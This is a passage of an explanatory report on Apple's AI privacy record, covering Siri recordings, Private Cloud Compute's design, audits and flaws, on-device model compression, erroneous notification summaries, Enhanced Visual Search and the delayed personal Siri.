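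Apple learned new words from the system, such as "bruh" and "tryna", and found that many people were typing "lov" and "kno". They were accidentally hitting the suggestion bar above the keyboard when reaching for the last letter.

Differential privacy only works for statistics about groups, however. It can't help an assistant find one person's restaurant booking, because the noise it adds would ruin the answer. In the same 2016 announcement, Apple acknowledged that Siri sent data to its servers, but said it did not use that data to build user profiles.

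### The Siri recordings

In July 2019 The Guardian reported that Apple contractors regularly heard confidential conversations while grading Siri's performance. Apple had not plainly told customers that people might listen to their recordings. A contractor told the paper that the recordings included medical discussions, drug deals and couples having sex. Many came from accidental activations, since Siri could mistake the sound of a zip for "Hey Siri". Apple replied that it used less than 1% of daily requests for grading and did not attach the recordings to users' Apple IDs.

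*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) warns that seamless design tends to hide the human work that keeps a system running. Siri clearly hid such work from its users, who thought they were talking only to a machine. Some of them had activated it by accident.

Apple suspended the grading within about a week and apologised at the end of August. From October, with iOS 13.2, it kept audio only from people who agreed to share it, and said only its own employees would listen. It still kept computer-generated transcripts. These changes were improvements, but customers still had to trust Apple to follow its own rules. A bug in iOS 15 later turned the sharing setting on for some people without asking them, and Apple said in 2022 that it was deleting the recordings.

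The more important change came with iOS 15 in September 2021. On iPhones from 2018 or later, an on-device model turned speech into text, so the audio of a request no longer left the phone by default. Siri could set a timer or open an app without an internet connection. Questions that needed the web still went to a server, but as text. By not collecting recordings, Apple removed most of the need for a promise about them. This is the best privacy protection in its record before 2024. Private Cloud Compute would later need to offer comparable protection for data that does leave the phone.

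The lawsuit over the old recordings, *Lopez v. Apple*, lasted much longer. At the end of 2024 Apple agreed to pay $95 million, about nine hours of its profit that year, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered people in the United States who had owned a device with Siri between September 2014 and December 2024. They could claim up to $20 each for as many as five devices. Before lawyers' fees, the fund was enough to pay the full $20 on 4.75 million devices. Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted the individual recordings it collected before October 2019 and to explain online how people choose to share audio.

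Some plaintiffs said they had seen advertisements for things they had only talked about near their phones. Apple denied ever using Siri data for advertising, and the settlement did not resolve the question. To claim a payment, people had to swear that Siri had switched on by accident during a conversation they meant to keep private, so those who had not noticed Siri recording them could not honestly claim.

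## How Apple Intelligence and Private Cloud Compute protect data, 2024 to 2025

When Apple announced Apple Intelligence on 10 June 2024, it wanted to keep personal data on the phone, as it had done with recordings of Siri requests since 2021. But it also wanted features that needed models too big for a phone, so it compromised by using models in three places. A small model ran on the device. Apple's first technical report on the subject, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, gives its size as about 3 billion parameters. A larger model ran on Apple's servers, inside Private Cloud Compute (PCC). If neither suited a request, Siri could pass it to OpenAI's ChatGPT with the user's permission.

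Users could not easily guess which requests left the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Macs and an iPhone to find out. On a Mac in 2025, the work was split like this:

| Task | Where the model ran |
|---|---|
| Proofread or rewrite text, or change its tone | On the Mac |
| Show short automatic previews in Mail | On the Mac |
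| Generate images and emoji, or clean up photos | On the Mac |
| Summarise text, or turn it into key points, a list or a table | PCC |
| Follow a custom writing instruction | PCC |
| Summarise an email or suggest a reply | PCC |

When a user asked for a friendlier version of a letter, the letter stayed on the Mac, but asking for a summary of it sent it to a data centre. The software chose where to process each request without notifying the user, and Apple offered no setting to use only local models. In this case, AI that goes unnoticed works against privacy. Users can check a log on the device, but only afterwards.

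Dittmar and colleagues also write that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a person's email to PCC, because Mail summarises every message. This is probably wrong, since they themselves found that the automatic previews ran on the Mac.

The hand-off to ChatGPT, which arrived in December 2024, was much easier to notice because Siri asked permission before sending a question, document or photo to OpenAI. Apple said it hid the user's IP address and that OpenAI would not store requests from people who hadn't connected a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's own data policy applied to those who had. These requests did not go through PCC, so its technical protections did not cover them. OpenAI could read what users sent, and they relied on its promise about how it would handle the data.

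### Fitting a language model into a phone

Apple (2025) described its second generation of models in a technical report that July. The on-device model still had about 3 billion parameters, but Apple had compressed most of them to 2 bits each. At the usual 16 bits, the model would have needed eight times as much memory:

- at 16 bits, 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 gigabytes
- at 2 bits, 3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 0.75 gigabytes

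The oldest phone that runs Apple Intelligence, the iPhone 15 Pro, has 8 gigabytes of working memory. The uncompressed model alone would have taken three quarters of it. The compressed model is somewhat larger than 0.75 gigabytes because Apple used 4 bits for the table that turns tokens into numbers and added a component for reading images.

Two bits can represent only four values. Apple used −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale that varies across the model. Where the scale is 0.02, each weight (the main kind of parameter) must be −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 or 0.03. A weight of 0.017 becomes 0.01, and one of 0.2 becomes 0.03.

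Rounding a finished model this crudely would greatly reduce its quality, so Apple rounded during training. The model made its predictions with the rounded weights, and the training algorithm adjusted the precise weights to reduce the errors. The algorithm had to ignore the rounding when calculating those adjustments, because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value. Training also adjusted the scales. Afterwards Apple added small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, and trained them to recover some of the lost quality.

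Apple tested the models before and after compression on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device, before | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| On-device, after | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server, before | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, after | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

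Compressing the on-device model to an eighth of its size therefore led to about one more wrong answer in every 30 exam questions. That seems a worthwhile tradeoff. But in a shorter web post on the same models, Apple (2025) reported a 1.5% improvement on MMLU after compression. The technical report is probably more reliable, because it includes both scores and Apple later updated the post's charts to match it.

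The on-device model's small number of parameters reduced its quality far more than compression did. Even uncompressed, it scored 12 points below the server model, and Apple told app developers that it was not meant to be a chatbot for general knowledge. The server model scored 80.2 in Apple's comparison with outside models, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, already more than a year old, scored 85.7. These weaknesses explain why Apple needed the server model in addition to the on-device one, and GPT-4o in addition to the server model.

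Dittmar and colleagues later found a way to send their own questions to PCC and gave its model the same exam. When they used Apple's 2024 method, which shows the model five solved examples first, it scored lower than Apple had reported. When they let it reason step by step, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview still scored 16.7 to 22.8% higher. Dittmar and colleagues partly attribute the weak performance to Apple's privacy-first design, since Apple, unlike its competitors, doesn't learn from users' requests. But encrypting and deleting requests does not make a model's answers worse, and most of the gap is probably due to Apple having built a weaker model.

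Apple has since replaced both models with ones it built using the technology behind Gemini, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026). The basic design of PCC stayed the same.

### What Private Cloud Compute has to prevent

Apple can deliver an iMessage without reading it, but a server has to decrypt a request before a model can process it. In theory, homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted data. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the alternatives in June 2024 and concluded in *PCC* (2024) that this technique could not yet handle large language models. Apple therefore had to let the server decrypt the request and then restrict what the server could do with it.

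Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original description of the system, sets out five requirements, each meant to address a way ordinary cloud services can leak data.

| Requirement | What it means | The attack or accident it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | Someone steals, demands or stumbles on stored requests |
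| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the privacy rules, without relying on outside components | A machine that directs traffic logs thousands of readable requests during a repair |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no special way into a running server, even in an emergency | An administrator copies user data, or a criminal steals the administrator's password |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can go after one person's data without attacking the whole system | An attacker takes over one server and steers a chosen person's requests to it |
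| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers really run it | The operator publishes clean software and runs something else |

Apple built the servers around its own chips, with a cut-down operating system based on those of the iPhone and the Mac. It left out the remote login and debugging tools that data centre staff normally rely on. It also left out general-purpose logging, so only measurements that Apple specifies and reviews in advance can leave a server. These omissions must make the servers harder to repair.

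### One request, step by step

Suppose a user in 2025 asks Mail to summarise a long message from Anna.

1. Software on the phone classifies the request. Summaries need the larger model, so the phone puts together Anna's message, the instruction and the name of the model it wants.
2. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company runs. The relay handles the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the request. Apple's servers can process the request but don't receive the address.
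3. A load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, sends back a short list of servers that are likely to be free. It has no information about who is asking.
4. Each of those servers supplies a signed record of the software it is running. The phone checks that this software appears in a public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed the check can open it.
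6. A gateway checks a single-use token attached to the request. The token proves that an eligible device sent it, without identifying the device.
7. One server decrypts Anna's message, runs the model and returns the summary.
8. The server deletes the message and the summary.

The relay protects the user's identity only if its operator and Apple don't combine their records, which could let them match IP addresses to requests. The relay also can't remove a name from the message itself. If Anna signs her email and mentions where the user works, the server processes those details too.

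Steps 3 and 5 make it difficult to spy on a particular person. If an attacker secretly controlled one server in a thousand, that server could open only a small and fairly random share of requests. To read one person's requests reliably, the attacker would need to control many servers, which Apple would be more likely to notice.

The token in step 6 relies on a blind signature, which lets Apple sign something without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone picks a number m for the token and a second random number r. Apple has a public key e and a secret key d, which undo each other, and everyone does the arithmetic modulo a large number n, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n.

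- The phone sends Apple m × r^e, which looks random.
- Apple signs it by raising it to the power d. The result is m^d × r, because (r^e)^d = r.
- The phone divides by r and is left with m^d, a valid signature on m.

When the token comes back with a request, Apple can verify its own signature on m, but it has never seen m before and can't tell which phone it signed for. The phone does this twice. It first identifies itself to Apple to get a long-lasting pass, and later exchanges the pass, through the relay, for a batch of single-use tokens.

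Most of the protection depends on step 4. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no encryption scheme can force a server to delete something it has decrypted, so deletion depends on what the software does. Hardware in the server computes a fingerprint of all the software, which changes if anyone alters even one character. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that cannot leave the chip, and Apple certifies that key when it installs the server. The public log is append-only, so Apple can add a release to it, but outsiders can tell if Apple removes one.

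If Apple wanted to run software that copied requests, the log would provide two safeguards that an ordinary privacy policy does not. Phones would not send anything to the software if Apple left it out of the log, and logging it would leave permanent evidence for researchers to find.

Apple also planned for mistakes in the deletion software. Each server encrypts its storage with a random key that it replaces at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable after a restart. The server also regularly discards and recreates the areas of memory that handled requests.

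### What outsiders can inspect

In October 2024, shortly before the first Apple Intelligence features reached the public, Apple opened Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to researchers. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a detailed security guide, the server software, source code for some important parts and a virtual research environment. The environment runs a slightly modified PCC server on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and researchers can change the software there and watch how it behaves.

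Apple pays researchers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs any code with any permissions on a PCC server, and up to $250,000 for access to a user's request data outside the protected area. It pays up to $150,000 for access to such data from a privileged position on the network, up to $100,000 for running undeclared software on the servers, and up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure of data.

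Trail of Bits called the design exceptional and said it went beyond most other cloud AI services. It was judging the plan before launch, not the working system, but later evidence gives little reason to disagree.

This openness has gaps. Apple publishes source code for only part of the system, and researchers cannot compile that code into exactly the files that Apple's servers run (a reproducible build). They have to study the finished programs, from which Apple has removed the labels that would make them easier to follow. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. A phone may therefore send data to a server running software that outsiders have not yet been able to examine, although the log entry ensures that researchers can identify it later.

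Apple also commissions an outside audit. The audit report posted in June (Apple, 2026) found that Apple's controls over preparing and certifying its servers had worked during the year to April 2026. This is useful evidence about the hardware, which researchers can't examine from home. The audit did not cover users' phones, the accuracy of the AI's answers or requests to ChatGPT.

### The flaws found so far

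Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol. They also found that answers from PCC did not depend on earlier requests. This fits with Apple's promise to delete requests, but doesn't prove that Apple deletes them, since a server could keep a copy without using it in later answers.

They found several mistakes in how Apple handles tokens. "Single-use" tokens worked two to five times. Tokens copied from one Mac worked on another, even though Apple's documentation said the servers check that a token and a pass belong together. Each token contains a number that the phone calculates from its pass and a random value called a salt. Anyone with the token, the pass and the salt can tell which requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes a request receives all three, so an attacker would have to break into that server.

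The most telling flaw was that PCC accepted the pass even after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. Apple's published source code includes a check that should have rejected it, but Apple had apparently not switched the check on. None of these flaws exposed what anyone had written, but this one shows that a researcher can read the right code and still misunderstand what the service does. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

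A more serious flaw became public on 18 May 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) states that an attacker in a privileged network position, such as control of network equipment, might have been able to leak sensitive information. The cause was an error in how the servers handled file paths. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, an attacker may have been able to write files with full administrator rights while a server was starting up, and send data about the AI's operation to an outside machine. Apple paid the researcher who reported the flaw $150,000. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists every release before 5E290.3, which fixed the problem, as affected.

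This was the kind of leak Apple had removed ordinary logging to prevent, so its guarantees were weaker in practice than Apple had promised. But an outsider found the flaw, and Apple paid for the report and fixed it. Outsiders would have been much less likely to find such a flaw in an ordinary cloud service.

In November 2026, *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) raised a more fundamental criticism, which does not depend on a bug. It argues that a phone can check which software a server runs but not what that software does with the data. The paper examines Apple Reference Image, a new feature that sends raw photographs to PCC so that Apple can certify them as genuine. Apple says it does not train its models on users' private data, and the paper asks whether PCC could prove this.

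The researchers built a small imitation of Private Cloud Compute with two versions of the server program. Both converted photographs to JPEG files, but the second also ran one step of AI training on a small copy of each picture and kept part of the result. They entered both in their imitation of the public log. Across 27 photographs, both passed every check and returned identical files. When they removed the second program from the log, the checks rejected it, as intended.

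The data that the second program kept was enough to rebuild the small copy. In the first layer of their network, the training adjustment for each weight equals the adjustment for a neighbouring number, the bias, multiplied by the brightness of one pixel in one colour:

weight adjustment = bias adjustment × pixel value

Dividing the first by the second gives the pixel value. A 64-by-64-pixel picture in three colours has 12,288 such values. At four bytes each, they take up 48 kilobytes, which is how much the program stored per photograph. It had in effect saved a copy of the picture in the form of training data.

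Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this, and their experiment did not involve Apple's servers. They also approved the dishonest program themselves, whereas Apple would have to publish such a program, and a researcher might well spot it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the phone's automatic check but weak evidence that Apple could cheat undetected. It does mean that users depend on researchers reading the software, which is slow work without reproducible builds. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple block permanent storage and outgoing connections for programs that don't need them. These restrictions would be easier to verify than good behaviour in general.

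### Where the protection stops

PCC protects a request only from when the phone encrypts it until the answer comes back. Spyware on the phone, or anyone who knows the passcode, could read Anna's message before encryption and the summary after it arrives.

Private Cloud Compute also protects only the requests that go through it, and in 2025 many Siri requests did not. In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) found that when people dictated WhatsApp messages or iMessages to Siri, the text went to other Apple servers. This happened even when Siri did not need the servers to complete the request, CyberScoop (2025) reported from the Black Hat security conference. Siri also sent the names of recordings people were playing and information about which apps they had installed.

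Apple's new guarantees did not cover the dictated text. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but a person who dictated one to Siri also sent Apple a copy. Few users can have known this. Apple's advertising for Apple Intelligence encouraged them to think Siri and PCC were parts of the same private system, so this gap is more serious than any of the token mistakes.

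Finally, users have to trust Apple's hardware. Apple designs the chip that signs the record of a server's software, and it issues the certificate that authenticates the chip. Before sealing each server, Apple photographs its components in high resolution, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. These precautions should stop most tampering by others, but they offer less protection against Apple itself or a government that could compel it to act in secret. Apple also writes the phone software that checks the log, so it could weaken that check through an update without changing the servers.

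## Two Apple AI features that failed or surprised users, December 2024 onward

Apple's notification summaries and Enhanced Visual Search both drew complaints in the winter of 2024–25. The summaries ran on the phone itself. Enhanced Visual Search, which finds landmarks in photographs, used encryption that Apple's servers could not undo. Neither used Private Cloud Compute, but in principle both protected personal data at least as well as it does. The problem was that people could not easily tell what the software had done, so the two features are a good test of whether AI should go unnoticed.

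### The false headlines

Apple Intelligence can replace several notifications from one app with a single short summary. The feature reached British iPhones in December 2024. That same week, the BBC reported, it showed some readers of BBC News alerts a summary that said "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The real alert described an angry outburst outside court by the "CEO shooting suspect", so the model probably misidentified who had been shot. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

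The false sentence appeared beside the BBC's name and logo, though the BBC had never written it. People decide how far to believe a headline largely by who published it. The two accurate items probably made the false one more believable. Apple marked summaries with a small icon, but the icon did not make clear that a language model had rewritten the words. Anyone with doubts could open the stack and read the original alerts, but summaries are meant to make that unnecessary.

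Apple's summaries contained other errors. In November, a summary of New York Times alerts included "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister. On 3 January 2025, a summary named Luke Littler world darts champion hours before the final, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. He won that evening, so some readers may never have learned that the alert was false when they saw it. Another summary the same day said that the "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about another player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

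Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that it is irresponsible to let a model summarise headlines without human review. Apple could hardly have provided that review, because each phone generated its own summaries from whatever alerts had arrived, and the BBC thought most of them were probably unique. BBC editors could not see the summaries that appeared under the BBC's name unless a reader sent a screenshot. Apple could not see them either, so running the model on the phone, which is very good for privacy, made mistakes harder to catch.

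Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, suggested showing three headlines and cutting each one off when it ran out of room. This would sometimes hide the important part, but readers can see that a headline is incomplete, and cutting text can't add an event that never happened.

### Apple's response and the new labels

Apple declined to comment on the BBC's complaint in December and first responded on 6 January. It said that its AI features were in beta, that the summaries were optional, and that an update in the coming weeks would show more clearly when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Reporters Without Borders, a group that defends press freedom, said this "just transfers the responsibility to users" (the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*).

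Ten days later, Apple gave in and suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. Summaries for other apps stayed but now appeared in italics, and Apple added a warning about possible errors to the settings screen. Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Neither a language model nor a newsroom can meet that standard, but a newsroom knows what it published and can correct its mistakes.

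News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and reached the public that autumn. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes a new screen where people choose the categories of app to summarise. Those who chose news saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary now carried the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". The first one also offered a choice to continue or turn the feature off, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*.

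The permanent label is the best of these changes because it shows people, as they read a summary, that AI wrote it. Italics alone don't, since most people have no reason to associate them with AI. The red warning is honest but awkward for Apple. If people have to check each summary against the original headline, it saves them no effort, and saving effort is the most convincing part of Ternus's case for unnoticed AI.

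Labels also can't help with errors of emphasis. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), a study by the nonprofit AI Forensics, had Apple's on-device model summarise 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was White, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. The researchers also gave the model 70,000 workplace scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. It picked one of them in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed a gender stereotype, so about half of all the summaries (0.77 × 0.67 = 52%) made a stereotyped choice.

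AppleInsider objected that the researchers had written deliberately ambiguous messages. This objection is fair for the pronoun result, because people who text each other usually know who "she" is. It matters less for the ethnicity result, which compares stories that were otherwise the same. AI Forensics accessed the model through Apple's developer tools, so summaries of real notifications may differ somewhat. Still, hardly anyone would notice that summaries mention ethnicity more often for some people than for others, though a reader might well find "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" odd.

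### How Enhanced Visual Search matches a landmark

On 28 December 2024 the software developer Jeff Johnson wrote that he had found an unfamiliar setting in the Photos app on his iPhone, already switched on. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* explains that the feature lets people search for, say, the Golden Gate Bridge and find their pictures of it, even when the pictures have no location attached. Apple's list of landmarks is too big to fit on a phone, so the phone has to ask a server. Apple describes the process in a technical article from October 2024:

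1. A model on the phone looks for a part of the photo that may show a landmark.
2. It turns that part into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar-looking places get similar lists.
3. Apple has sorted its landmarks into groups. The phone holds a typical embedding for each group and picks the group closest to its own.
4. The phone encrypts the embedding with a key that never leaves it.
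5. It sends the encrypted embedding and the name of the group to Apple through an outside relay, as with PCC, along with some fake requests.
6. The server compares the encrypted embedding with every landmark in the group, without decrypting it, and returns encrypted scores.
7. The phone decrypts the scores, chooses the best match and adds the landmark's name to the photo's local data.

Step 6 uses homomorphic encryption, the technique that PCC could not use. To score a match, the server multiplies each number in the phone's embedding by the corresponding number in the landmark's and adds up the results. A high total means the two embeddings are similar.

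A toy version with small numbers shows how this can work. The phone has a secret key, s = 7. To encrypt a number q, it picks a random number a and a tiny error e, and sends the pair

(a, a × s + 100 × q + e)

Suppose the embedding is (3, 2). With a = 523 and e = 2, the 3 becomes (523, 3963). With a = 310 and e = −1, the 2 becomes (310, 2369). The landmark's numbers are 4 and 5, so the server multiplies the first pair by 4 and the second by 5, then adds them together:

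(2092 + 1550, 15852 + 11845) = (3642, 27697)

The phone removes its key by calculating 27697 − 3642 × 7 = 2203. It then divides by 100 and rounds to get 22, which is the correct score, 3 × 4 + 2 × 5. The server did all the computation on the embedding without access to the 3, the 2 or the 22.

Anyone could crack this version quickly. The real system uses polynomials with very large coefficients, and Apple chose its settings to withstand future quantum computers too. Without the errors, the key would be easy to work out, but they grow with every calculation. Here, errors of 2 and −1 became a combined error of 3, which rounding removed. After too many steps, rounding would no longer remove them, which is partly why the method suits a short sum like this one and not a large language model.

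Encryption matters even though the photo stays on the phone. *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024), the Apple researchers' paper behind the system, cites work showing that embeddings can reveal up to 92% of the original data.

The server can still read one thing, the group the phone picked in step 3. A request for a group made up mostly of Parisian monuments suggests a trip to Paris. The phone could hide its choice by having the server search every group each time, but that would be very slow. In tests on 3.2 million entries, Wally handled 7 to 29 times as many requests per second as a system that searches everything.

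The phone sends fake requests to obscure its choice of group. They provide differential privacy, which Apple also used for keyboard statistics. But here the noise is in the requests and doesn't affect the answers, because the phone discards the replies to its fakes. Apple set epsilon at 0.8 for each person's photo library, so whatever the server receives is at most e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely with that person's requests as without them, apart from a roughly one-in-a-million allowance for failure. Asi and colleagues used a stricter epsilon of 0.1 in their tests, which gives a factor of 1.1. Apple's setting is still far stricter than the Mac's daily total of 16 in 2017.

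Like PCC's guarantee, this one also depends on the relay staying independent of Apple. It also depends on enough phones sending fake requests. This design is still better than PCC for the few tasks simple enough to use it, because users don't have to trust a server to delete what it has read.

### "Consent is always necessary"

Johnson did not claim to have broken any of these protections. *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search* (Tsai, 2025) collects his posts and many of the replies. Johnson had no interest in the feature, so for him any risk outweighed the benefit, and he thought the decision was his to make. He later argued that Apple had provided privacy as secrecy, meaning that nobody else can read the data, but had ignored privacy as ownership, meaning that the owner decides what happens to it.

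The reply was that nothing readable had left the phone. Thomas Claburn of The Register wrote that if everything works as Apple claims, with no leaks, the company can see neither the picture nor the name of the landmark. That is a good answer to anyone worried about Apple looking at their photos, but it doesn't answer Johnson, because a phone's owner may still want to know why nobody asked before sending data from it, even if Apple can't read that data.

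The cryptographer Matthew Green said he would have loved to study the design of Apple's photo landmark feature first, but he found out about it only after his phone had switched it on, during a holiday on which he had taken about 400 photos of recognisable places. The developer Michael Tsai said people can't really opt out of something that begins sending data before they have used it. Apple had published a technical article in October, but iPhone owners don't look there for news about their phones. According to an extract from The Register in beSpacific's *Apple auto-opts everyone into having their photos analyzed by AI for landmarks*, Apple's privacy notice for the feature was dated 18 November, about three weeks after the feature is thought to have arrived.

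Encryption also doesn't limit what the server checks for, so it can work perfectly in a system that serves a purpose its users would reject. One of Tsai's readers pointed out that a government could order Apple to add other images to its list of landmarks and have phones report any matches. The requests would still reveal nothing to the server. Apple would also have to change the phone's software, which researchers might notice, and nobody has produced evidence that this has happened.

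Johnson's rule is too strict. If consent were always necessary, an iPhone would have to ask before checking for updates. Apple uses similar encryption to identify callers and to fetch company logos for emails, and few people would want to be asked about each. Photographs are different because they are so personal and because Apple had spent years telling people that what happens on an iPhone stays there. In Pixel Envy's *Apple Photos’ ‘Enhanced Visual Search’ Matches Possible Landmarks Remotely*, Nick Heer sensibly concluded that Apple had built the feature responsibly in nearly every way but made it hard to trust by explaining it poorly and turning it on by default.

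### Noticing and agreeing

The two cases weaken the argument for unnoticed AI in different ways. Readers can't properly judge a headline or report a mistake in it if they don't know that a model wrote it. In the second case, people can't refuse to share data about their photos, or correct the results, because they don't know that their phone is sending the data out. Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac discovered only by looking that the photo feature had labelled some of his London skylines as San Francisco, Montreal and Shanghai.

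Apple's best defence is that asking users for permission more often would not help much. Web users in Europe often accept cookie notices without reading them. If a phone asked about every feature, its owner would do the same, and would soon pay less attention to the requests that matter, such as whether an app may use the microphone. On this view, a safe default protects people better than a question they answer without thinking, and homomorphic encryption makes the default about as safe as it can be.

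This is a strong argument against constant prompts, but a weak one against asking once. Apple showed this with news summaries by asking once and then relying on a label that needs no answer. Few people would mind an extra tap to find their holiday pictures, so Apple could also have asked in Photos the first time someone searched for a place, when the question would have made sense.

One technical argument for leaving the feature on by default is that in Wally, the number of fake requests each phone must send is inversely proportional to the number of phones taking part. If only one in ten owners agreed to take part, each phone would have to send ten times as many. But Asi and colleagues tested Wally with batches of 500,000 requests, and Apple has more than 2.5 billion active devices, so a small minority of volunteers would probably be enough.

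Apple does not seem to have changed its position. Its *Photos & Privacy*, dated 12 December 2025, still describes Enhanced Visual Search as a feature people can turn off.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what companies must tell people about AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, although a later amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the second of these duties:

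- Providers of AI that deals directly with people, such as a chatbot, must make sure those people know it is AI, unless that is obvious.
- Providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by physical characteristics, must tell the people concerned.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. The same goes for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

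Siri AI should meet the first duty easily. It is harder to tell how the rules apply to news summaries. They concern matters of public interest, but each one appears on a single phone, so it probably doesn't count as "published". The marking rule exempts AI that doesn't substantially change the meaning of its input. A faithful summary might qualify, but the false summary "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" clearly would not, and Apple can't know in advance whether a phone's summary will be accurate. Apple's visible label is more useful to readers than what Article 50 probably requires, because someone glancing at a lock screen can't see a mark that only software can detect.

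Article 50 helps Johnson even less. It covers what AI produces, not the data a phone sends out to produce it, and Enhanced Visual Search does not converse with users or publish anything. His complaint belongs under data protection law, where Apple could argue that data it can neither read nor link to anyone is not personal data.

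## Why the Siri promised in 2024 was late

Most of the features Apple announced on 10 June 2024, including the troubled notification summaries, reached users within ten months, but the new Siri took more than two years.

Apple (2024) described three new abilities for Siri. With personal context, Siri would find answers in the user's own data. If asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", it would find the flight details and check them against live flight tracking. With onscreen awareness, a user who received a friend's new address could tell Siri to add it to that friend's contact card. Siri would also take hundreds of actions inside apps, such as sending the photos from Saturday's barbecue to Malia.

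In the keynote video, Siri answered an Apple manager's questions about when her mother's flight would land, what they had planned for lunch and how long the drive from the airport would take. Apple mostly used the future tense for these abilities in its written announcement, but under one picture it wrote that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions". Apple Intelligence would arrive that autumn, with some features following over the next year, so customers could expect the new Siri by about June 2025.

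Apple then used it to sell the iPhone 16, released in September 2024. The phone otherwise lacked major changes, according to The Star's *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes the best-known advertisement, "More Personal Siri". The actor Bella Ramsey sees a man waving at a business event, can't remember his name, and asks Siri who Ramsey had met at a café a couple of months earlier. Siri supplies the name, which no customer's iPhone could do.

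### The delay, from March 2025 to September 2026

On 7 March 2025, Apple told a few journalists that the more personal Siri would "take us longer than we thought" and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year". TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025) reproduces the statement, which gave no reason. Gruber (2025) thought the statement sounded like a reset rather than a delay of a few more months, and he was right. Apple withdrew the Ramsey advertisement, which had been running for several months.

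Craig Federighi addressed the delay in one sentence when he opened Apple's developer conference that June. He said the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Liedtke, 2025, *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI*, Associated Press). Apple indicated that the new Siri would not arrive before 2026.

AppleInsider's *Apple execs explain Apple's position in the AI race* summarises two interviews that Federighi and Joswiak gave that week. Both insisted that the software in the 2024 video had really been running, and Joswiak scoffed at the term "demo ware". Asked whether Apple could keep up, Joswiak said that people sometimes use AI features when "you don't even realize that you're using Apple intelligence", and that this was the goal. Ternus made the same claim to ABC nine months later. The claim is a reasonable answer to people who ask why Apple has no chatbot, but it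 does not address the complaint of people who bought a phone for an assistant that had not arrived.

The date slipped again in 2026. PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors on Siri AI* mentions reports from 11 February that features planned for iOS 26.4 in March would probably move to May and September. On 8 June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI as "an entirely new version of Siri", with the personal context and onscreen awareness it had promised two years before. Apple released it to the public as a beta on 14 September.

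From the promise to the release took two years, three months and four days:

730 days (10 June 2024 to 10 June 2026) + 96 days (to 14 September 2026) = 826 days

The new Siri was about 15 months late by Apple's original timetable. The delay was 18 months for Korean speakers. Apple had advertised personal context in Korean for early April 2025, and it arrived in October 2026.

### The first architecture and its replacement

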